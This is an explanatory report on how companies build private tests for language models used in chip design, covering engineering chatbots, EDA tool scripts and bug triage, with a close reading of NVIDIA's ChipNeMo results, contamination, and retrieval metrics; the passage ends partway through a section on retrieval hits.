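# Testing language models for chip design work without shared benchmarks: engineering chatbots, tool scripts and bug triage

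## The three tasks and why they lack a shared test

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, check and lay out chips. Their work involves a lot of text, including specifications, manuals, tool scripts, logs and bug records. Chip companies now use language models on this text for several tasks, including three discussed here. A chatbot answers engineers' questions about a design or a tool. A script generator turns a request in English into code that a tool can run. For bug triage, a model summarizes bug reports that are too long to read quickly and suggests who should handle each problem.

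A company that wants to rely on such output needs to know how often it is right. For ordinary programming, it could look up a model's results on public tests. For these jobs, it usually has to write its own test, because the documents, tools and bug records that a test would draw on are mostly confidential. NVIDIA wrote its own tests and published much of the method. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) trained a family of language models on the company's design material and tested them on all three jobs. The models and their scores are long out of date (the current version of the paper dates from 2024), but the tests are still worth examining.

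### From specification to sign-off

A chip begins as a written specification of what it must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers translate the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually written in Verilog, that describes what the circuits do with their data in each clock cycle. Verification engineers then look for places where the RTL doesn't match the specification. They simulate the design with testbenches, which are programs that feed it inputs and check its outputs, and they prove some properties mathematically.

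Synthesis software next turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, and layout software places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires between them. Static timing analysis checks, without simulation, that signals arrive in time on every path. When they don't, engineers change the layout, or sometimes the RTL, and run the analysis again. Sign-off is the final set of checks a design must pass before manufacture. An error that these checks miss can force the company to make the chip a second time. In *LLMs in Digital EDA*, Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) put the cost at millions of dollars and the delay at several months.

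No single person knows all of this, so engineers ask each other. *A Mixed Open-Source and Proprietary EDA Commons for Education and Prototyping* (Kahng, 2022) describes design teams that routinely have thousands of engineers. The questions in the ChipNeMo paper include which mailing list handles build problems and what a certain buffer in a certain unit is for. (The buffer puts memory replies that arrive out of order back in the order of the requests.) PC Gamer quotes Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, as saying that senior designers spend an enormous amount of time explaining simple things, such as how a texture unit works, to junior ones. Liu, Ene and colleagues cite internal studies in which debugging and checklist tasks took up to 60% of a typical designer's time. That figure covers far more than waiting for a colleague's answer, so it is at best a loose upper limit on what a chatbot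 could save.

Engineers use scripts to control their design tools. Most commercial EDA tools take commands in a scripting language called Tcl, and a tool's API is the set of commands or functions that a script can use to control it. NVIDIA published two typical requests. One asks for a Tcl script that finds the logic between two pins, to run in a commercial timing tool. The other asks for Python code that counts the flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) inside a rectangle of the layout, using a library that NVIDIA wrote for itself. Both are small jobs, whereas a complete layout flow often needs thousands to tens of thousands of lines of Tcl, according to *iScript* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Kahng counted more than 10,000 combinations of commands and options in a modern layout tool. What an engineer learns about one tool applies only partly to others. *ChipLingo* (2026) reports that tools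 differ in command syntax and workflow, so engineers spend hours on manuals and forums.

Bug reports accumulate at every stage, even after the first silicon comes back. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an engineer wants to know how much current a block draws in a finished chip, to compare with the estimates made before manufacture. The report lists a module, a description, test conditions, a severity and a priority, followed by numbered comments in which colleagues ask what exactly the engineer wants. Other reports contain pasted logs and code. Engineering managers read this database to check a project's status. A bug summary is a short account of one report and its comments. Bug triage means deciding what the failure is, how urgent it is, whether somebody has already reported it, and who should handle it.

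### Why public tests are scarce

Companies keep their chip designs secret, and nobody is in a position to pool them. In *Revolution or Hype?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted that there is many orders of magnitude less public design data than text that language models normally train on, and that companies guard their most advanced designs closely. The paper was written for a conference panel with members from universities, IBM and the EDA vendor Synopsys. An EDA vendor may see the designs of many customers, but it has to keep each customer's data separate.

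Tool licences add a legal obstacle. Standard licences for commercial EDA software, as Kahng summarizes them, forbid users to disclose the documentation, the command language or the tool's reports, and also forbid benchmarking. The software firm Sigasi quotes a Synopsys clause that bars customers from telling any third party the results of benchmarking the product, and adds that the other large vendors do the same. Synopsys' *HAPS Terms & Conditions*, a contract for prototyping hardware, contains a very similar ban. It is unclear whether such clauses cover a test of a language model whose scripts run in the tool, since the test does not measure the tool's own performance. The ban on disclosing manuals and command languages is a more direct problem, because a test of script writing consists mostly of that material.

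Vendors have somewhat loosened their restrictions on sharing scripts. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reports that talks with the major vendors led to policy changes that let researchers post their Tcl scripts on GitHub. A script published with TILOS's *Synthesis, Place & Route (SP&R)* carries a notice that Cadence holds the copyright on the commands and reports in it and gave permission to share them. The change helps academics but doesn't cover a chip company's production scripts, and an outsider who has a script still needs a licence to run it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues call execution in a commercial tool expensive, restrictive and non-reproducible. They settled for a syntax check followed by a model grader (a language model that scores another model's output) in their own public test of layout scripts.

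Some of what engineers need from a model exists in only one company, such as NVIDIA's Python library. A general model has had no chance to learn that library's functions, and a high score on a test of them would not measure how well the model handles another firm's library. Many chatbot questions also have answers that are specific to one company, such as which mailing list to use for build problems, so they cannot have a shared reference answer (the expert's answer against which a tester compares the output). In its printed examples, the NVIDIA team replaced the names of hardware units, commands, chips and users with placeholders, which leaves the examples readable but makes them useless as test items. If a company published the real examples, later models would train on them, causing contamination (the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data).

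So each group has tended to test on its own tasks. In *ZhuLong*, which describes a script-writing system from the memory maker Changxin, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier projects used ad hoc tasks and different protocols, and that several never ran the scripts they judged. This makes comparisons across companies weak. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) compared OpenAI's o1-preview with ChipNeMo on script writing and preferred o1-preview for its comments and its suggestions for extending the script, such as counting other types of cells. The task looks very much like the flip-flop example that NVIDIA had published. Such a judgment gives some indication of how helpful a script appears, but hardly any of whether it would run against a library that no outsider can use.

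Unlike the three tasks, writing RTL from a description has shared tests. Verilog is a public standard, free simulators run it, and small exercises in it are not confidential. A tester can describe a circuit in English, have a model write the Verilog, and simulate the result in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad program does no harm. The attempt passes if the outputs match the expected ones. Testers usually report pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. NVIDIA researchers published VerilogEval, a test of this kind with more than 150 problems, in 2023. By August 2026, an overview by Youngman and colleagues described the standard RTL tests as saturated, with leading systems scoring above 95%. Public material is still limited. Hardware languages make up less than 0.1% of public code, according to the same overview, and *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) observes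 that the Verilog designs in open repositories lack matching specifications or testbenches. But researchers everywhere can work from the same material, which is not true of a timing tool's manual or a bug database.

### How NVIDIA chose its tasks

The ChipNeMo team began by asking NVIDIA's design groups where a language model might help, and sorted the replies into four categories. The first was code generation, which covered design code, testbenches and scripts for internal tools. The second was answering questions about designs, tools and infrastructure, and the third was analysis and reporting. The fourth was triage, meaning help with debugging a design or tool problem from its logs and reports.

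The team picked one application from each of the first three groups: script generation, the engineering chatbot, and bug summaries. It left triage for later research, but the bug application included a task usually considered part of triage, recommending who should take the bug. The application also produced a summary of the technical details and a summary for managers. People scored the quality of the suggested assignees from 1 to 7. The team did not test other parts of triage, such as judging urgency or finding duplicates.

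In *Silicon Volley*, an October 2023 post on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt reported that the bug tool had been the best received of the three. The post also describes a model with 43 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from the first version of the work. The figures people now cite come from the revised paper and from different models.

### What ChipNeMo consists of

In that revised paper, Liu, Ene and colleagues started with LLaMA2, a general language model that Meta released in 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They made it a domain-adapted model by training it further on chip design text and code. They first added about 9,000 entries to its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, so that common chip terms would take fewer tokens. Then they continued the training on 24.1 billion tokens, about nine tenths of which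 came from inside NVIDIA. Design source code made up 47% of the collected text, but much of it had no explanatory notes, so the team cut its share of the training to about a quarter and raised the share of documentation from 18% to 34%. Bug records made up a tenth. For the largest model, this training took some 20,500 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's A100 chips, a little over 1% of the time needed to train LLaMA2 from scratch.

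A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer requests. The next step, alignment, trained it to do so using example questions with good answers. Nearly all the examples came from general chat collections. The team's own experts wrote the other 1,430: 302 on design knowledge, 480 on scripts and 648 on bugs.

The team ran this step in several versions, which differed in whether they included the experts' examples and in the training method. These differences are needed to understand the later results. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the good answers. For the alternative, SteerLM, the team first trained a separate scoring model on public answers rated for correctness, helpfulness, verbosity and other qualities. The scoring model then rated the experts' answers, and ChipNeMo learned to write answers from a question together with a set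 of ratings. Users can then ask for an answer with high ratings.

| Name in the paper | Experts' chip examples | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| ChipNeMo-SFTᴳ | left out | ordinary fine-tuning |
| ChipNeMo-SFT | included | ordinary fine-tuning |
| ChipNeMo-Steerᴳ | left out | SteerLM |
| ChipNeMo-Steer | included | SteerLM |

The raised G stands for "general" and marks the models that were not trained on the experts' examples. The paper's main comparisons use ChipNeMo-70B-Steer. It also reports results for LLaMA2-70B-Steerᴳ, which had the general SteerLM training but was not trained on the chip text. The gap between that model and ChipNeMo-70B-Steerᴳ is the fairest measure of what the chip text added.

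Two details complicate the comparison of methods. The SFT models were trained on 128,000 general chat examples and the SteerLM models on 56,000 from a narrower source, so a difference between their scores may not come from the method alone. The scoring model, which lacked chip expertise, also tended to rate the experts' answers a little low on quality, helpfulness and correctness, and the team used those ratings unchanged.

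The last component is retrieval (RAG). When an engineer asks a question, a small separate model compares it with passages from a document store and gives the closest ones to the language model along with the question. A retrieval is a hit if those passages include the one that holds the answer, and a miss otherwise. NVIDIA adapted an existing retrieval model to its documents with 3,000 automatically generated training samples. To make each one, another language model read a random passage and wrote a question that the passage answers. Because retrieval is separate from the language model, the team could switch it on or off and also use it with GPT-4.

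### Chip design models in late 2026

Most of the products of 2026 are agents, in which a language model calls design tools, reads their output and tries again. *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (Evertiq, 2026) covers one such product, and Synopsys planned to make a platform of seven specialized agents generally available by the end of the year, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). Siemens sells agents too. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that the vendors mean different things by autonomy and that the older tools still check the agents' work. Script writing has improved quickly. In August, ZhuLong reached 78.5% pass@1 on a public set of 158 tasks, and in November *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) reported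 92.4%. More than 30,000 NVIDIA engineers use a specialized version of the coding assistant Cursor, according to Tom's Hardware. NVIDIA also still uses ChipNeMo, which now routes bug reports to designers automatically, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*. That goes beyond the written suggestions that people rated in the ChipNeMo paper. According to Dally's account in Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA is still a long way from designing chips without people.

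## Building a test set from a company's own material

To build its own test, a company has to choose tasks, collect items (single questions or requests), write reference answers and sort the items by difficulty. It must also keep the items out of the model's training data and decide who may see them. A mistake at any step can make the score misleading. An easy mistake when choosing tasks is to test something more convenient than the work itself, as NVIDIA's multiple-choice tests for ChipNeMo illustrate.

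### ChipNeMo's multiple-choice tests

Liu, Ene and colleagues wanted a quick numerical check on the many models they trained, so they worked with NVIDIA's experts to write multiple-choice questions modelled on MMLU, a widely used public test of academic and professional knowledge. They wrote 94 questions on NVIDIA's designs, 74 on scripting, 70 on bugs and 227 on general circuit design. Each question had at least one complex answer option, meant to be difficult for people with little expertise. The team gave the models five solved examples before they answered, and averaged the results of five runs with different examples.

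| Multiple-choice test | LLaMA2-70B (% correct) | ChipNeMo-70B (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA designs | 52.3 | 76.6 | 58.4 |
| Scripting | 64.9 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| Bugs | 56.9 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| General circuit design | 67.0 | 71.7 | 79.0 |

These scores would have led a company to pick the wrong model for both writing scripts and handling bugs. GPT-4 scored higher on scripts, but when the models had to write them, ChipNeMo-70B-Steer beat it on all six of the team's tests, though by only four points on one. ChipNeMo scored higher on bugs, but people rated GPT-4's technical summaries 6.30 out of 7 on average and ChipNeMo's 5.05, and GPT-4 also led on summaries for managers and on suggested assignees. The scores picked the better model only for design questions, where ChipNeMo also gave the better chatbot answers.

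The two reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because the multiple-choice gaps were small. GPT-4 led on scripting by between two and three questions out of 74, and ChipNeMo led on bugs by fewer than two out of 70. Averaging five runs evens out the effect of the solved examples, but every run uses the same questions. The tests also used different versions of ChipNeMo. The multiple-choice scores are for ChipNeMo-70B before alignment, while the scripts and summaries came from the later chat model. GPT-4 was a chat model in all the tests.

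A comparison within one model family avoids some of these problems. Training on chip text raised LLaMA2-70B's score on the bug questions by almost nine points. The team also gave the models with and without this training the same general SteerLM training, and had people rate their summaries. The chip text raised the rating of technical summaries only from 4.95 to 5.00 and left managerial summaries at 5.35, although the rating of suggested assignees rose from 4.73 to 5.45. Liu, Ene and colleagues suspect that summarizing needs less chip knowledge than the other tasks. If so, the bug questions measured chip knowledge that the summaries barely used.

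Multiple-choice questions add another problem, since picking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro. Several models changed rank when they had to answer in their own words. A company can roughly check its own questions by giving a model only the options and seeing whether it beats chance.

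Free-form questions alone are not enough, because a model can answer them well and still write scripts that fail. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 90 open questions about chip layout and on writing layout scripts. GPT-5-mini scored 80.0% on the questions and GPT-5.5 scored 80.4%. On scripts for Synopsys' IC Compiler II, a layout tool, GPT-5-mini scored 5.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%. Across the study, about 92% of the failed scripts used the right command with the wrong arguments. A model can answer many questions about a command if it knows what the command is for, but it also needs the exact arguments to write a script.

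Multiple-choice questions can still reveal a training run that has gone badly wrong. When the ChipNeMo team tried a much higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) on its smallest model, the average over the four tests fell from 49.8 to 25.5. But a company choosing a model for writing scripts needs test items that involve writing them.

### Experts, work records and generators

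Experts can write items from scratch. They know which mistakes are serious and can supply an answer with each item, but their time is expensive. They also tend to write with a document open, so their questions reuse its wording. NVIDIA's designers wrote the chatbot's 88 questions by hand from a set of internal documents. The specification questions came directly from particular passages, and the retrieval model found the right passage more easily for these than for questions on testbenches and build problems. Liu, Ene and colleagues think engineers more typically ask questions that match a passage less closely.

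Work records preserve what people asked, including what they left out or got wrong. Their main drawback is repetition. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech, which runs a language model for more than 200 internal applications, built a test from about 100,000 queries a month. Most queries came from a few templates in which only a name or a number changed, so a random sample was full of near copies. Methods that only maximized variety gave some applications far too much weight.

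T-Tech masked the changing parts of its queries, grouped the queries that then looked alike, and gave each group test items in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 900 queries thus gets three times as many items as one with 100, instead of nine times as many. This gives rare requests a larger share of the test set than they have in everyday use, so a plain average over the items doesn't reflect everyday performance. To estimate that, a tester has to weight each group's average score by the group's real frequency.

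A bug database suits this method well because every record begins with somebody's own description of a problem. Script archives are harder to use because they contain answers but not the requests for them. The ChipNeMo team made training examples by collecting production scripts from design experts and having its own models add comments. The experts then corrected the comments and wrote a matching request for each script. A company could make test items this way, but whoever writes the request already knows the solution and will tend to mention everything it needs. NVIDIA also built an interface where engineers can request a script and run it. Saved requests from such an interface would make better test items because the engineers wrote them before any solution existed.

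Automatic generation is by far the cheapest source. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEDA*, produced 10,000 pairs of requests and tool settings for four stages of chip design: synthesis, placement, building the clock network, and routing. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. The researchers list the settings that a script may contain, with the valid range or options for each.
2. A program picks one or more design stages and draws values for their settings. It stores the result as the reference answer.
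3. A language model turns those settings into a request, written as a command, a conversational question or something close to code.
4. A rule-based check confirms that the request mentions the intended stages and values. If it doesn't, the model writes another.

Because the answer comes before the request, nobody has to work it out afterwards. One example request in the paper is to synthesize a design called b14 with a fanout limit (a cap on how many inputs one gate may drive) of 4.74, and the matching entry contains only that setting and value. An engineer would be unlikely to ask for 4.74, which looks like a random draw from an allowed range.

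Requests made this way nearly always have a complete and valid answer, but real requests often don't. An engineer may ask for better timing without saying on which paths, name a clock that isn't in the design, or give two limits that can't both be met. The right response may then be a question or a refusal. AutoEDA has a component that caps values outside the valid range and fills in missing ones, but items drawn from valid settings hardly test it. Some generated items are also too easy to be informative. The routing requests contained no values to extract, and both AutoEDA and a GPT-4o baseline given example scripts to copy scored 100 out of 100 for similarity to the reference.

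Lu and colleagues also trained their model on output from the same pipeline, so its high scores show mainly that it can interpret the kind of requests the pipeline produces. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a project on translating plain-language requirements into a formal logic about timing, guards against this with an extra test of about 200 requirements that people wrote in English and Chinese without the generator's templates. A chip company could do the same with a few dozen real requests. If a model does well on the generated items and badly on the real ones, the generated score is a poor guide to everyday use.

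Generators can also write questions from documents, as *YourBench* (2025) does. Its developers limited contamination by using only documents published after 1 March 2025. The multiple-choice version needs care, because when Chandak and colleagues examined a copy of MMLU made with YourBench, their small model picked the right option 61% of the time without seeing the questions.

### How two script tests gathered their items

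Two script tests from 2026 combined several of these sources. For iScript-Bench, a set of 116 layout tasks, Xu and colleagues collected scripts from experts, "real-life needs" and online communities. They checked the syntax automatically and had people check what each script did. The paper doesn't report how many tasks came from each source, so readers can't tell how much of the score reflects actual work.

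Liu, Hou and colleagues give the shares for EDA-Eval-PyAether, the 158 tasks they used to test ZhuLong. PyAether is the Python interface to a layout and schematic tool from the vendor Empyrean.

| Source of the tasks | Share |
|---|---|
| Reference pages for the tool's API | 61.4% |
| Examples in the documentation | 27.2% |
| Internal training materials | 7.6% |
| Anonymized practical cases | 3.8% |

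The paper calls these 158 tasks real-world, but only six are practical cases, and nearly nine in ten come from documentation. Tasks drawn from documentation test whether a model can find a documented function and call it correctly. They are a weaker test of whether it can solve problems that nobody has matched to a function yet. Domain experts reviewed every task, but a review can only remove bad items, not add kinds of request missing from the sources.

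A follow-up by the same company enlarged the set to 449 tasks on four commercial tools. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Run, Read Back, Refine* that the tasks come from vendor documentation that others may not redistribute. A company that builds a test from manuals therefore still faces the licence problem.

### Reference answers and difficulty

Many script requests have more than one right answer, so Li and colleagues recorded several acceptable scripts for each task to allow for different tool versions and equivalent commands. Three experts independently reviewed all questions and answers, and the team ran the reference scripts to confirm that they worked.

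A reference answer can also require something the request never mentioned. In *Run, Read Back, Refine*, some failures came from such gaps. One script applied an extra filter when counting the connections in a layout and found 1,869, while the reference had 1,872. In other tasks, the wording left a boundary case open, and the same model passed in one run and failed in the next. A second expert can find these gaps by solving the item from the request alone. If that expert's script also fails, the item probably needs repair. A vague request from a real engineer may be valuable as it is, but its reference answer should then describe a good reply, such as asking which clock the engineer means.

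Language models can draft reference answers for people to check. Tsymboi and colleagues report that annotators at T-Tech accepted 97.7% of the drafts for classification tasks and 85.2% of those for information extraction without changes. This saves a lot of time, but a reviewer may accept a plausible draft that differs from what they would have written, so a company might have experts answer a small sample without seeing the drafts.

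Difficulty is hard to label, because models sometimes do better on tasks labelled medium than on those labelled easy. NVIDIA's "easy" and "medium" script tasks had solutions of one to four lines, while engineers chose the "hard" ones from real use. On the Tcl tool, GPT-4 solved 20% of the easy tasks and 52% of the medium ones, and ChipNeMo-70B-Steer also did better on the medium set. The medium scores are less certain because that set had only 27 tasks, compared with 708 easy ones. iScript-Bench has 54 tasks that need a single line or command, 36 that combine commands, and 26 that also need programming logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, got 13% of the simplest tasks and 22% of the middle group right at the first attempt. A single obscure command can evidently be harder for a model than several familiar ones.

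Matching tasks across languages doesn't guarantee equal difficulty either. Liu, Hou and colleagues rewrote nearly all of the PyAether tasks for SKILL, the scripting language of a Cadence tool, to hold difficulty constant. Without any tools, the same model scored 14.3% on the PyAether version and 33.2% on the SKILL version. With documentation search and a sandbox, it scored higher on PyAether, at 82.5% against 59.1% on SKILL. Difficulty labels still help ensure that a test contains more than one-line commands, but a tester should check the results before assuming that a higher level is harder.

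### Keeping items out of training

*VeriContaminated* (2025) reports contamination rates near 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on two public sets of Verilog exercises, VerilogEval and RTLLM. A private test avoids this as long as outsiders never see it. But a company that trains its own model can contaminate its own test, because the bug records and scripts it would use as test items are also good training text.

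A model trained on a company's designs can reproduce them closely. *VeriLeaky* (2025) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on a public Verilog dataset mixed with in-house designs. Under some settings, up to 46.5% of the code the model generated resembled the in-house originals.

NVIDIA included bug records in ChipNeMo's training text and gave extra weight to tool scripts written by people. It removed duplicate files by comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents. This catches only exact copies, so a bug report with one new comment counts as a different file. The team took care that its multiple-choice questions did not overlap with the experts' alignment examples, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check against the much larger text used in the earlier training stage. The paper calls the 30 bugs in the summary test a hold-out set but doesn't specify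 which stage of training they were held out of.

Any leak would have favoured ChipNeMo, since GPT-4 had presumably never seen NVIDIA's internal records. A leak therefore can't explain why GPT-4 won on bug summaries, but it could explain part of ChipNeMo's lead on scripts, particularly on the hard tasks taken from real use. ChipNeMo had to learn NVIDIA's Python library somehow, and training on other scripts that use it is legitimate, but training on the very script that the test asks for is not.

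A company can separate training and test material by date, by project and by removing near copies. Suppose it has six bug records to divide:

| Bug | Chip | Opened | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | January | Timing script stops at an unnamed clock |
| 2 | A | May | Same failure as bug 1, with a longer log |
| 3 | B | February | Memory test hangs after reset |
| 4 | B | May | Power report leaves out a block |
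| 5 | C | February | Bug 3 again, because chip C reuses the block |
| 6 | C | May | Layout tool crashes on a rotated cell |

If the company splits by date and trains on everything up to March, it can test on bugs 2, 4 and 6. This resembles daily use, in which new bugs appear on chips already covered in the training text. But bug 2 repeats bug 1, which is in the training text. If the company splits by project and holds out chip C, it tests on bugs 5 and 6, which shows how well the model performs on a new chip. But bug 5 repeats bug 3, which is also in the training text. Removing near copies leaves bugs 4 and 6 in the date test and only bug 6 in the project test. If the company has not trained the model yet, it could instead keep bug 5 in the test and take bug 3 out of the training text. A test of whether a model can spot duplicate reports, however, needs both copies, and both should stay out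 of training.

A program can find near copies by breaking each record into short runs of words, then dividing the number of runs that two records share by the number that occur in either. MinHash estimates this ratio from small samples, which makes the comparison practical for millions of records. Tsymboi and colleagues used it to remove training examples that resembled their test items. With bug records, it helps to strip standard text and mask path names first, because long logs full of standard text can make unrelated bugs look alike and different path names can hide a real copy. Links between duplicates in the bug database are also useful, because two engineers may describe the same failure in entirely different words. *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026), which deals with sales chats, gives the general rule that translations, repeated prompts and successive snapshots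 of one conversation must all stay on the same side of the split.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a period stops being clean once a later model trains on it, so testers who split by date have to keep collecting tasks and decide for each model which ones still count. They also have to choose which date in a record to use. A bug opened in February may have received its decisive comment in May, in which case the training data of a model trained up to March can include the problem but not the solution. That model can still retrieve a report from May if the document store is up to date, so the tester should freeze the store or remove the test records and their copies from it. For hardware code, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) recommends private test sets that a program keeps renewing. This keeps the items recent, but they have the same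 blind spots as other generated items.

### Who may see the items

People who train a model or adjust its prompts should ideally not see the test, because they may unintentionally fit the model to it. But in-house experts are scarce. According to the ChipNeMo paper's list of contributions, the same groups supplied both the training examples and the test sets for each application, and the chatbot group also ran the evaluation. Even if no item appeared twice, the two sets probably shared wording habits and ideas of what makes a good answer. That would have helped the ChipNeMo versions trained on the experts' examples. A company with enough experts can have different people write the two sets.

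To compare an in-house model with one hosted by an outside provider, a company has to send its test items to that provider. The contract determines whether the provider may store them or train on them. Removing passwords, names and account details first is sensible, but *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* warns that automatic redaction can miss details that identify someone from context, and advises having a person review the selected examples. On a chip project, an unusual combination of block sizes might identify a product as surely as its name would. Heavy redaction can also spoil an item by removing details needed to answer it. A company can withhold some items from every provider at first, then later test whether a hosted model does noticeably better on the items it had already been sent.

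## Testing an engineering chatbot

A chatbot that uses retrieval can fail in four ways. The search may miss the passage that contains the answer. The language model may misinterpret the passage or add something that isn't in it. The answer may cover only part of the question. When the documents contain no answer, the chatbot may invent one instead of declining to answer. A single score for the finished answer doesn't show which of these failures occurred, although each needs a different fix.

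### A measure for each failure

Suppose an engineer asks, "How do I start the nightly regression for unit A, and who do I email if it fails?" (A regression is a batch of tests that a team reruns to see whether recent changes broke anything.) One passage in the document store gives the command, and another gives the mailing list. The retrieval model fetches eight passages, including the one with the command but not the one with the mailing list. The chatbot gives the correct command but makes up a plausible address.

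The simplest measure of the search is the hit rate, where k is the number of passages fetched for each question:

$$\text{hit rate at } k = \frac{\text{questions with an answer-holding passage among the first } k}{\text{all questions}}$$

The example counts as a hit because the passage with the command is among the eight. Recall is stricter. Pu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Customized Retrieval Augmented Generation and Benchmarking for EDA Tool Documentation QA*, define it for a single question as

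$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{relevant passages among the first } k}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

which gives 1/2 here. If every question has exactly one relevant passage, average recall and the hit rate are the same.

To measure faithfulness, a tester can split the answer into claims and calculate the share that the fetched passages support. To measure completeness, the tester lists the facts in the reference answer and calculates the share that the chatbot got right. The table compares the answer above with one that gives the command and states that the passages don't include a contact.

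| Measure | Answer with an invented address | Answer that admits the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | yes | yes |
| Recall | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Faithfulness | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| Completeness | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two answers differ only in faithfulness, so a test that just counts facts from the reference answer would give them the same score. A faithful answer can still be wrong if the manual it repeats is out of date.

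To test whether a chatbot declines when it should, a company needs some questions that its documents can't answer. It should report the share of these that the chatbot declines and the share of answerable questions that it declines by mistake. Both are needed because a chatbot that declined every question would be useless but still get full marks on the unanswerable ones.

### ChipNeMo's chatbot test

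Liu and colleagues measured hits and had people give each answer one overall rating. The 88 questions covered three areas: specifications for architecture, design and verification; documentation on testbench regressions; and documentation on the build infrastructure. For each question, the designers recorded a reference answer and the paragraphs needed to answer it. The document store contained about 1,800 documents, which the team split into 67,000 passages of roughly 512 characters each.

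The retrieval model fetched eight passages per question. Training on NVIDIA's documents had made it about twice as accurate as before and 30% better than Sentence Transformer, a widely used alternative. People then rated the chatbots' answers, with and without retrieval, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval, all questions | Hits only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.84 | 4.52 | 4.77 | 4.04 |
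| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 1.81 | 3.86 | 4.18 | 3.22 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Steerᴳ | 1.99 | 3.46 | 3.68 | 3.00 |
| ChipNeMo-70B-Steerᴳ | 5.12 | 5.68 | 6.02 | 4.78 |
| ChipNeMo-70B-Steer | 4.80 | 5.26 | 5.58 | 4.39 |
| ChipNeMo-70B-SFTᴳ | 4.68 | 5.06 | 5.18 | 4.79 |
| ChipNeMo-70B-SFT | 4.89 | 5.06 | 5.39 | 4.17 |

Retrieval raised the average rating of every model, but it helped most where the model knew least about NVIDIA's chips. Training on chip text made a bigger difference. Of the two Steerᴳ models, the one trained on chip text scored 3.13 points higher without retrieval and 2.22 points higher with it. Without any passages, it was rated higher (5.12) than GPT-4 was with the right passage in its prompt (4.77).

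ChipNeMo may have been trained on the documents the questions were about, which could explain part of that advantage. Training on a company's documents is useful, but new ones appear every week, and the model has to rely on retrieval for those. A few questions about documents written after training would show how much of the advantage remains.

The Steerᴳ version was the best chatbot. Adding the experts' chip examples lowered the average rating from 5.68 to 5.26. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the SteerLM quality ratings, which did not suit the examples well. In the paper's main text, retrieval improves ChipNeMo-70B-Steer by 0.56, but in the detailed results that gain belongs to Steerᴳ, and Steer gains only 0.46. The paper's headline rating of 6.0 also seems to be for Steerᴳ and to cover only retrieval hits.

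### Ratings when retrieval misses

Liu and colleagues remark that answers were generally better with retrieval even when it missed, because related passages still helped. This is true of the three models that had no training on chip text, but three of the four ChipNeMo versions were rated lower on misses than without retrieval. GPT-4's rating rose from 2.84 without retrieval to 4.04 on misses, and the two LLaMA2 models also gained at least a point. Among the ChipNeMo versions, Steerᴳ fell from 5.12 to 4.78, Steer from 4.80 to 4.39, and SFT from 4.89 to 4.17, while SFTᴳ gained 0.11.

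A plausible explanation is that even a passage from the wrong page gives GPT-4 some of the company's vocabulary and an idea of how its tools work. ChipNeMo already learned much of this in training, so the same passage may only distract it. Pu and colleagues give an example of this from OpenROAD, an open-source set of chip layout tools. A user asks how to place one pin on a certain metal layer, which requires the command place_pin. If the search returns the page on place_pins, which places all the pins, the model gives the wrong answer.

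However, the ratings without retrieval are averages over all the questions, while the ratings for misses cover only the questions where the search failed. Those questions are probably harder, because retrieval worked less well on the testbench and build questions, whose answers often needed more context than a single passage gave.

Suppose the search succeeds on 60 questions and fails on 28. Without retrieval, a model averages 5.5 on the 60 and 4.0 on the 28, or 5.0 overall. With retrieval, it averages 4.4 on the 28. A table like NVIDIA's would compare that 4.4 with the overall 5.0 and show a drop, even though retrieval had raised the average on those 28 questions from 4.0. So the ChipNeMo ratings don't prove that bad passages did harm. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's real gain on misses may have been larger than 1.2 points.

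Comparing ratings with and without retrieval on the missed questions alone would settle this. The comparison needs no new ratings, because people have already scored both sets of answers.

The share of questions that were hits, calculated from each model's average ratings for hits, misses and all questions, is about 66% for GPT-4 and 73% for ChipNeMo-70B-Steer. It should be the same for every model, because the search doesn't depend on which model writes the answer. Perhaps the shares differ because people did not rate every answer from every model. The ratings for misses are based on no more than about 30 questions per model.

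### Hits that don't answer the question

The ChipNeMo paper shows two retrieval hits of very different quality. In one, the question is what a certain buffer is used for, and the retrieved passage alone answers it fully.

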